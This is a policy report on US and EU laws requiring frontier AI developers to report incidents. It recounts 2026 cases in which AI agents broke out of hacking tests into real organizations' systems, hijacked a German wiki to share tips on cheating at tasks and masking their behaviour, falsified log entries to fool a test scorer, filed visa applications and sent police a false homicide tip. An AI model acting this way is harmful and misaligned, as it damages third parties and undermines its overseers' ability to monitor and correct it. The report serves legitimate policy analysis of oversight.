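# Incentives for AI developers to detect and report incidents involving their own systems

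## What must AI developers report, and what has to happen before a report is made?

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority, and sometimes the public, about an incident or near miss involving an AI system. In an incident, the system causes harm, or acts outside the limits set for it in a way that could cause harm. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Airlines, carmakers and chemical plants have worked under comparable reporting rules for decades, but the rules for AI are new. The most relevant ones here apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

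California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws requiring AI developers to report their most serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early and may leave the public unprotected if they wait. California chose to trust the companies to manage the risks, while making them disclose the evidence and giving government bodies the power to check it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, also treats mandated transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. These laws therefore depend heavily on what the companies tell the authorities.

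### Four steps at which a report can fail

For an authority to receive a useful report, the developer has to do four things. First, it has to look for incidents, which in practice means keeping records of what its models do and having people or software review them. Second, it has to recognize what it finds as an incident, and not treat it as a bug or a badly built test. Third, it has to report the incident. Fourth, it has to report everything relevant, including details that make it look careless. The first two steps make up detection. A report to an authority about an incident involving the developer's own system is a self-report, whether or not the law requires it.

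Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) finds a password in a shared folder during a coding job and uses it to copy files from a supplier's database. If the company running the agent keeps no logs, nobody there will know, and the supplier, if it notices, won't know who the intruder was. If the company does keep logs, an engineer may read them and blame a wrong permission setting. If the engineer raises the alarm, the company's lawyers may conclude that no law requires a report. If the company does report the incident, it may mention the copied files but leave out that the same thing had happened twice before. In the first three cases, outsiders see no report. But once an engineer has read the logs, at least one person knows something and could pass it on, and there are documents that a court could order the company to produce. A company that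 kept no logs has no such evidence.

Outsiders can seldom look for incidents and recognize them in the developer's place. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also expect that the models used inside a company will usually be more capable than the public ones and will sometimes run with fewer safeguards. These internal models have no customers who might notice a problem. When a model is released, each user sees only their own sessions, while the developer can usually see many users' sessions. Victims do sometimes notice incidents themselves. For example, the AI platform Hugging Face detected the July 2026 breach of its systems before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were behind it.

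Recognizing an incident also takes inside knowledge. Arnold and Llerena report that after that breach, outside experts wanted to know how hard the test environment had been to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had received, and how much the models differed from the versions on sale. OpenAI had the answers, which help distinguish a dangerous escape from a sloppy test. Independent evaluators see only their own tests and whatever else the developer chooses to show them.

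A developer that detects an incident also has reasons to keep quiet. Its exposure is everything it expects to lose if the incident becomes known, through damages, fines, investigations, lost business and lost trust. Much of that exposure comes from liability and litigation discovery. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, usually a duty to pay compensation; in an ordinary negligence claim, the injured party has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Litigation discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, so a frank internal memo about an incident may end up with the people suing over it. Two kinds of legal rule can reduce exposure. Privilege keeps certain communications or documents out of litigation discovery and evidence. For example, it protects a client's confidential request for a lawyer's advice,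 but not the underlying facts. A safe harbor reduces or removes a legal consequence for those who meet set conditions, such as prompt self-reporting.

### Who must report, to whom and by when

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first law of its kind in the United States. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it later amended to bring it closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) explains that the final version also gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois then passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. In Europe, the AI Act creates the duty to report, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models sets out steps a company can take to meet it. The dates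 and deadlines below come from the legal texts and a comparison by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | "discovering" the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No, starts January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or facts that support a "reasonable belief" |
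| Illinois, SB 315 | No, reporting starts January 1, 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours | Facts that support a "reasonable belief" |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes; duties since August 2, 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

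All three state laws also set a shorter, 24-hour deadline for telling an appropriate authority, such as the police, when a developer finds that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or badly injure someone.

The state laws also define a frontier developer the same way, as a company that trains, or starts training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. All frontier developers must report incidents, but many of the laws' other duties, and SB 53's fines, apply only to large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. California and Illinois encourage reports about models below the computing threshold but don't require them.

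The European line sits ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office can exempt a model above it or bring in a model below it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, and so has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The EU's category is the "serious incident", and the Code's deadlines depend on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
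- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report, and so is a serious security breach, even if nobody is hurt. The definitions in the state laws set a much higher threshold.

US federal law covers little of what these statutes leave out. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet led to concrete harm. General rules cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that the incident is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people after breaches that expose certain kinds of personal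 data. Alarming behavior that a company finds in its own testing may fall under none of these rules.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define the reportable event in identical terms, according to Arnold and Llerena. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
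2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to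 a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires several contestable findings at once. A developer could learn that someone has stolen its weights and owe California no report, as long as nobody has yet died or been injured as a result. The Hugging Face breach is the test case so far. It caused no physical injury and limited financial loss, which leaves only the deception category, and Arnold and Llerena work through its elements. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to solve the task; public accounts don't settle whether they tried to hide anything. The requirement that the behavior fall outside what the evaluation was designed to elicit is arguably met, because the evaluation aimed to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, not an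 attack on a real company. Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to show. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California itself found the breach fell short of the reporting threshold, so a company in OpenAI's position could lawfully have told the state nothing. An authority often needs the details of an event to judge whether it involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe, but under these laws the developer makes that judgment first, alone, and reports only if the answer is yes.

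### What starts the clock

California's SB 53, as published by CounselStack, requires a developer to report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". "Discovering" refers to the developer's own detection, but the reporting section does not specify whether a company has "discovered" an incident that sits unread in its logs, or one that an engineer has seen but nobody has classified. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), a news report on the New York law, describes California's rule as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place.

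New York and Illinois set a lower threshold for reporting. In the New York State Senate's published version of the amended RAISE Act, the 72 hours run from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or from the developer's "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois act uses only the reasonable-belief test. That test will probably start the 72 hours in most New York cases too, since a company will normally have grounds for a belief before it makes a formal determination.

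The difference matters for recognition. Take a safety team whose logs show a model switching off a monitoring tool under circumstances that look deceptive and dangerous. The team has not agreed on what the logs mean. Under California's wording the company can argue that it has discovered some odd logs and not, so far, a critical safety incident. Under the Illinois wording what counts is whether the facts it has learned would support a reasonable belief, and the company can't postpone the deadline by postponing the meeting at which someone draws the conclusion. (It can still argue about whether the belief would be reasonable, and with a definition this intricate that argument may not be hard to make.)

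None of these triggers does much to make companies look for incidents. If a company keeps no logs and so never learns the facts of an incident, its 72-hour deadline never starts. The European deadlines have the same gap because they also start only when the company becomes aware of an incident. Even the federal rule on publicly traded companies requires a report only after the company determines that an incident is material.

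A few duties apply before anyone has noticed an incident. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to track serious incidents and to tell the businesses and users who rely on their models where to report problems. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. California and Illinois also require summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment a large developer makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. This duty applies only if the developer makes such an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty covers only risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them less rigorously.

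### What the report has to contain

A developer can detect an incident and report it on time, yet still tell the authority very little. The reporting form described in California's statute covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards "may" file an amended report, but the reporting section doesn't require it to. Illinois copies these provisions almost word for word.

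The European Code requires far more than California's form. According to METR, reports under the Code include a root cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns found in monitoring after release, and the corrective measures the company has taken or recommends. The company has to send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. It also has to keep its documentation for at least five years. A report under the Code would include much of what outside experts wanted to know about the Hugging Face breach, while California's form has a place for almost none of that information.

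The state laws do penalize lying. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 also sets fines for prohibited statements. A ban like this might cover a report so selective that it misleads, but it probably doesn't cover an accurate report that is only two sentences long.

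Members of the public can also file reports in California and Illinois. Under the statutes, officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On August 21, 2026, a month after it disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company had once opposed the law and was the first major AI lab to call for changes to it. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

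The monitoring proposal would require developers to look for incidents, whereas SB 53 only requires them to report incidents they find. It would also move the threshold for reporting from harm that has happened to conduct that could cause it. However, OpenAI had in mind only behavior that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would not obviously cover a model that deceives its own developer without touching anyone else's systems, or a theft of weights by human intruders.

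California does not appear to have acted on the request. The legislative session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI published it, and the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on September 30. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights other AI measures from the session, including a state-recognized framework for independent audits and new protections for children who use chatbots. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that in late October legislators were still questioning AI executives at a hearing and calling for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards. In November, Ziosi et al. still listed ensuring that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks. Until New York's and Illinois's duties begin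 on January 1, 2027, SB 53, as originally worded, is the only one of the three state reporting rules in force.

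## Who found the AI incidents of 2026, and how did they become public?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had acted on other organizations' systems without permission. California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but none of these incidents is known to have become public through a report required by that law. People learned about them from a company that the models had hacked, from outside researchers and journalists, and from developers that went back through their own logs.

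### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Its staff analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but they didn't know whose model it was. By then they had also told law enforcement.

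OpenAI supplied the missing name on July 21. Its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had found the anomalous activity internally. The technical report that OpenAI published five weeks later gives a longer and less flattering sequence:

- Late May: an internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, where agents leave notes for one another, and notices agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't.
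- June 27: a monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test doesn't need to stop.
- July 5: after an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They take it offline, and the tests resume on July 7.
- July 11–13: agents break into Hugging Face.
- July 17: OpenAI, having learned of the breach, contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data is affected.
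- July 19: an alert points to unusual activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face.
- July 20: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts the company. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them in its own response to the breach. OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably involved.

OpenAI did get an internal alert, but only three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after the intrusion had ended. The alert concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems, which the company describes as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realize that its models had hacked anyone. Hugging Face might also have worked it out first, since its investigation had turned up an OpenAI hostname. Because Hugging Face already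 had this evidence when OpenAI went public, the case is a weak test of whether a developer will volunteer bad news that nobody else could trace.

OpenAI's main failure before July 19 was not recognizing what it had found. It kept logs, its tools raised alerts, and people read them. In late May, on June 27 and again on July 5, staff saw part of what was happening, and each time the testing continued or soon resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July 5 response were unaware of the message board and its significance, although another team had seen it weeks before. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. About eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the day OpenAI told Hugging Face.

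Within three days of OpenAI's July 21 announcement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls in the industry for a fuller account. A week after the announcement, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly.

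### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, agreed terms with the company on July 29 and published their findings on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms at length.

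OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators could address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the compromise extended, and how well the company had investigated and responded. The investigators also agreed not to cover whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern or how it had arisen in training.

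Because of these limits, the investigators could examine almost none of OpenAI's own detection. The sighting in late May came before the period under review, and the alert that started the company's response came six days after the period ended. The June 27 decision to let the test continue fell within the period, but judging the company's response was out of scope. The public has only OpenAI's account of these events, which the investigators had not seen before it came out and were not responsible for checking.

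OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts (records of what each agent did, including its raw reasoning) and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they spoke with nine of its researchers. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the agreement, but they state that it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions except where they say so. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. The material was too large for three people to read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and they write that they can't rule out that it misled them.

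The original plan was for the reviewers to spend two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and they substantially expanded and revised the report each time. Until the third visit, they had worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. If the review had ended after two days as planned, it would have relied on much more limited evidence.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) collected criticism of the review. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared it to a plane crash investigation in which the wreckage is already gone and the investigators have days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on the developers for access and have to weigh how hard they can push without losing it. The investigators call the exercise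 an excellent precedent. Their report describes in detail what the agents did, including that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack. It has almost nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew and when, because the investigators had agreed not to look into that.

### California's threshold

On August 10, a committee of the California legislature held a hearing on the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". In a statement to Mission Local, the San Francisco outlet that published Pho's article, the office added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This agrees with the reading that Arnold and Llerena had in July considered most likely.

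Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published. In July nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had tried to hide anything, which bears on the law's deception category. Wijk and colleagues later found that at least a fifth of the agents in their dataset had shown clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see. In the cases they examined, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. Even if that counts as deceiving OpenAI, which lawyers could dispute, the law also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state may well have been right under the statute, but it answered before the most relevant evidence was public. If the breach wasn't reportable, SB 53's reporting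 rule didn't require OpenAI to supply that evidence.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can't easily tell, because if no incident has reached the threshold, the state will receive no mandatory reports whether or not developers are obeying the law.

### The German wiki

The 18-day window also excluded an episode that had begun in May. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on September 4, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating at their tasks and masking their behavior. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents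 took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

The wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by creating backups. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were the first outsiders to publicly identify the activity. They found it in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agent behavior. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

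OpenAI may have known well before the researchers did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation, and that the wiki didn't belong in that report because it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI. From that timing, the researchers reasonably inferred that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down.

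The day after the Reuters story, OpenAI confirmed the episode but didn't say when it had learned of it. It argued that the wiki incident resembled misbehavior it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes OpenAI's plan to write one. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. On September 9, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents' activity extended beyond the wiki.

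OpenAI did send a report to the European Union. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a European Commission spokesperson confirming it, but he would not say when it had arrived. The date matters because the longest deadline in the EU's Code of Practice is 15 days from awareness, and Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks. If OpenAI filed only once the story was about to break, it may well have been late. But the deadlines apply only to serious incidents, and The Next Web notes that the wiki hijacking doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breaches and serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to fit the security breach category better, but the filing that the Commission confirmed concerns the wiki.

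### Did one company's disclosure lead others to look?

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement and in response to it. It went through 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. It notified those organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30.

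The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been sitting in the logs for about three months. The effects were real, if limited. In one case Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and in another it published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. This is much better evidence of voluntary reporting than the Hugging Face case, because no victim was about to expose the company. (OpenAI's announcement had probably changed the calculation, though. A developer that had kept quiet in late July and then been found out would have looked worse than it would have a month earlier.)

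The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9. Staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing an outside review. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Automated filters flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and that review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

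Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because Claude had repeatedly reasoned that it was inside a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It attributed those claims partly to its wish to publish quickly. If a law had required a report within a few days, the authority would have received the July explanation. Whether it later received the better September one would have depended on whether the law required updates.

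METR's terms for the Anthropic review were broader than those OpenAI had set. The review runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The terms also allow employees to share confidential information.

Anthropic did not find all of its incidents itself. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on August 4 that Claude had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Two cases involving American authorities became public in October. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on October 9 that Anthropic had disclosed incidents involving government systems, which drew a response from the White House. EconoTimes' *Anthropic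 Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts 20 visa applications filed on the State Department's website during tests, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when the problem was discovered. In the other case, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a fake tip while posing as someone with information about an unsolved killing (Viviani, 2026, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*). Both Anthropic and the police confirmed it.

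The May visa application came before the search of 481 million transcripts. Either the search didn't cover it, the search failed to detect it, or Anthropic judged it less serious than the four break-ins.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had hacked other companies during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Anthropic had publicly urged other developers on July 30 to review their logs. The timing is consistent with Meta and Google having done so, but doesn't prove it.

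### The cases side by side

The table compares the incidents from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own training and testing. The answers on SB 53 are based on California's interpretation of the Hugging Face breach and the law's high threshold for harm.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Who received notice, and when | When it became public | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
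| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI made the link on July 20 | Law enforcement by July 16, from Hugging Face; Hugging Face on July 20, from OpenAI | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | SB 53: no. EU: arguably |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki | From May, for about two months | Outside researchers in late August; OpenAI earlier, according to Reuters' sources | European Commission by September 7 | September 4 | SB 53: no. EU: unclear |
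| Claude models break into three organizations | From April | Anthropic, by July 24 | Affected organizations from July 27 | July 30 | SB 53: no. EU: arguably |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | Affected parties by September 9 | September 9 | SB 53: apparently not. EU: arguably |
| Claude models file visa applications and send a false police tip | Visa applications in May and August | Apparently Anthropic | US government by October 9 | October 9–10 | SB 53: apparently not |

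### What so few cases can show

The table includes only incidents that somebody disclosed. It leaves out those that developers never found and those they found but kept to themselves, unless an outsider came across them. For example, if Reuters' sources are right, people at OpenAI already knew about the wiki incident at the end of August, but a table drawn up then would have left it out.

For this reason, the table can't show how common such incidents are or which developer has the most. Anthropic's first search found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that rate covers only one company's hacking tests, and the search missed at least one other case. Three of the five rows are Anthropic's, which could easily be because it searched harder. A company that reviewed nothing would have no rows, and readers might think it was the safest.

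In all of these cases, a model interacted with something outside the company, such as a website, a business or a government office, where other people could notice the incident or later confirm it. Outsiders would have nothing to find if a model deceived its developer on a purely internal project, or if thieves stole model weights but never used or published them.

Even these few cases show that a developer can hold the evidence of a break-in for months without reading it, as Anthropic did, or see warning signs and underrate them, as OpenAI did. They also show that victims can fail to notice an incident, and that a careful first search can miss one that a second search finds. They don't show how often any of this happens. The delays in the table, which range from about a week to seven months, are probably misleading too, because they cover only incidents that someone eventually found. Any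 incident from the spring that is still unread in a log has already gone undetected for longer than most of those in the table.

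## When does it pay a developer to look for incidents and report them?

Anthropic's unread logs and OpenAI's missed warnings may both have resulted from ordinary carelessness. But a developer can also have a financial reason not to look for incidents, because once it finds one, it must either report it, which is expensive, or stay silent, which is risky. A simple economic model can help show when that reason is strong enough to matter and which legal changes would weaken it.

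### A model of looking and reporting

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to search the logs of one project, which may or may not contain an incident. Eight quantities matter, with all costs in millions of dollars:

- q: the probability that there is an incident
- c: the cost of the search
- d: the probability that the search finds the incident, if there is one
- p: the probability that outsiders find out about the incident if the developer doesn't report it
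- H: the developer's exposure if they do find out
- K: the extra penalty if it turns out that the developer knew and concealed the incident
- R: the cost of self-reporting
- b: the value to the developer of repairing the fault early

Searches miss things, so d is below 1. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing AI misalignment, gives examples. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets that the company later recovered by replicating the attacker's decoding.

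Start with a developer that has already found an incident. It can report, which costs R. Or it can keep quiet and lose H + K with probability p, an expected cost of p(H + K). (Early repair is worth b either way, so it doesn't affect this choice.) The developer reports if

R < p(H + K).

Now go back a step, to the decision to search. A developer that doesn't look still has an expected cost of pH, because the incident may come out anyway. It doesn't risk K, because it hasn't knowingly concealed anything. A developer that looks and finds the incident pays R or p(H + K), whichever is smaller, in place of pH, and it gains b. The search has a probability q·d of finding an incident, so the developer looks if

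c < q·d·[b + pH − min(R, p(H + K))],

where "min" means the smaller of the two costs. The bracket is the value to the developer of finding an incident that exists.

The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. Let p = 0.2, H = 100, R = 30 and K = 1. Silence costs 0.2 × 101 = 20.2, which is less than 30, so the developer conceals an incident it knows about. It reports only when K rises above 50. At K = 60, silence costs 32, so the developer reports. But the bracket has fallen from b − 0.2 to b − 10, so looking may no longer pay. The table adds two other changes, and its last column assumes that b = 5, q = 0.1 and d = 0.5.

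| Case | Cost of silence | Developer that knows | Value of finding an incident | Most it would pay for a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 20.2 | Keeps quiet | b − 0.2 | 0.24 |
| K = 60 | 32 | Reports | b − 10 | Nothing |
| K = 60, R cut to 15 | 32 | Reports | b + 5 | 0.5 |
| K = 60, p raised to 0.5 | 80 | Reports | b + 20 | 1.25 |

In the second row, the developer wouldn't search even if searching were free. The authority gets no reports from searches in either of the first two rows, and in the second the developer doesn't even repair the fault.

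This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. K enters the bracket only as a possible cost of having found something, so raising it can only make a search less attractive or leave it unchanged. Penalties for concealment can encourage developers to report what they find, but cannot by themselves make searching worthwhile. In the last two rows K has no effect, because R is below pH and the developer would report even if concealment carried no extra penalty.

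Concealment penalties are still useful because developers find some incidents by accident, as Anthropic did with its fourth break-in. A developer that values early repair enough will also search despite the penalty. But the state laws' deadlines start only once the developer learns something, so the penalties for missing them work like K, whatever their size.

The table points to R and p instead. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted safe harbors because companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one version, which would give reduced penalties or immunity to companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. That would lower R, and protecting whistleblowers would raise p.

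### When the developer already knows

The reporting half of the model follows an older result from the economics of law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes people who may commit a harmful act, know whether they have done so, and face some chance that an authority will examine and fine them. They report themselves if the fine for reporting is no higher than the expected fine for staying silent. If the authority examines one person in five and the full fine is 100, people will report themselves as long as the fine for reporting is at most 20.

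If the fine for confessing equals the expected fine for staying silent, an offender still pays 20 on average. The threat therefore deters as many people as before, but the authority no longer has to spend money examining those who confess. The discount for confessing has to grow as the chance of getting caught falls. It is 80% in this example, and would be 95% if the authority examined only one person in twenty. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small given the chance of getting caught.

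A discount larger than this weakens deterrence, and some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Guerrero and Innes studied US states' environmental self-audit laws from 1989 to 2003 and found that limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it.

Kaplow and Shavell also extended the model to several kinds of harmful act. In that version, the authority should most often examine people who report nothing, and should not examine those who admit to the worst acts. For AI, this would mean first inspecting the developers that never report anything. Public attention tends to go instead to the company that has just reported an incident, which raises R.

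Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. The first is that the authority controls everything an offender loses by confessing. For a developer, R also includes lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator can't waive. If those made up 25 of the 30 in the earlier example, a complete amnesty from fines would still leave R at 25, and a developer facing K = 1 would keep quiet. The second is that offenders know what they have done and have nothing to search for. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged this problem, noting that a firm may not know that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin.

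### When looking leaves evidence

So far we have assumed that p is the same whether or not the developer looks. In practice, a search produces memos and worried employees, and either can lead outsiders to the incident. Suppose that finding an incident raises p from 0.2 to 0.25. With K = 1, silence now costs 25.25, which is still less than a report, but the value of finding the incident drops to b − 5.25. If b = 5, that value is negative, so the developer doesn't look, even though the penalty for concealment is tiny.

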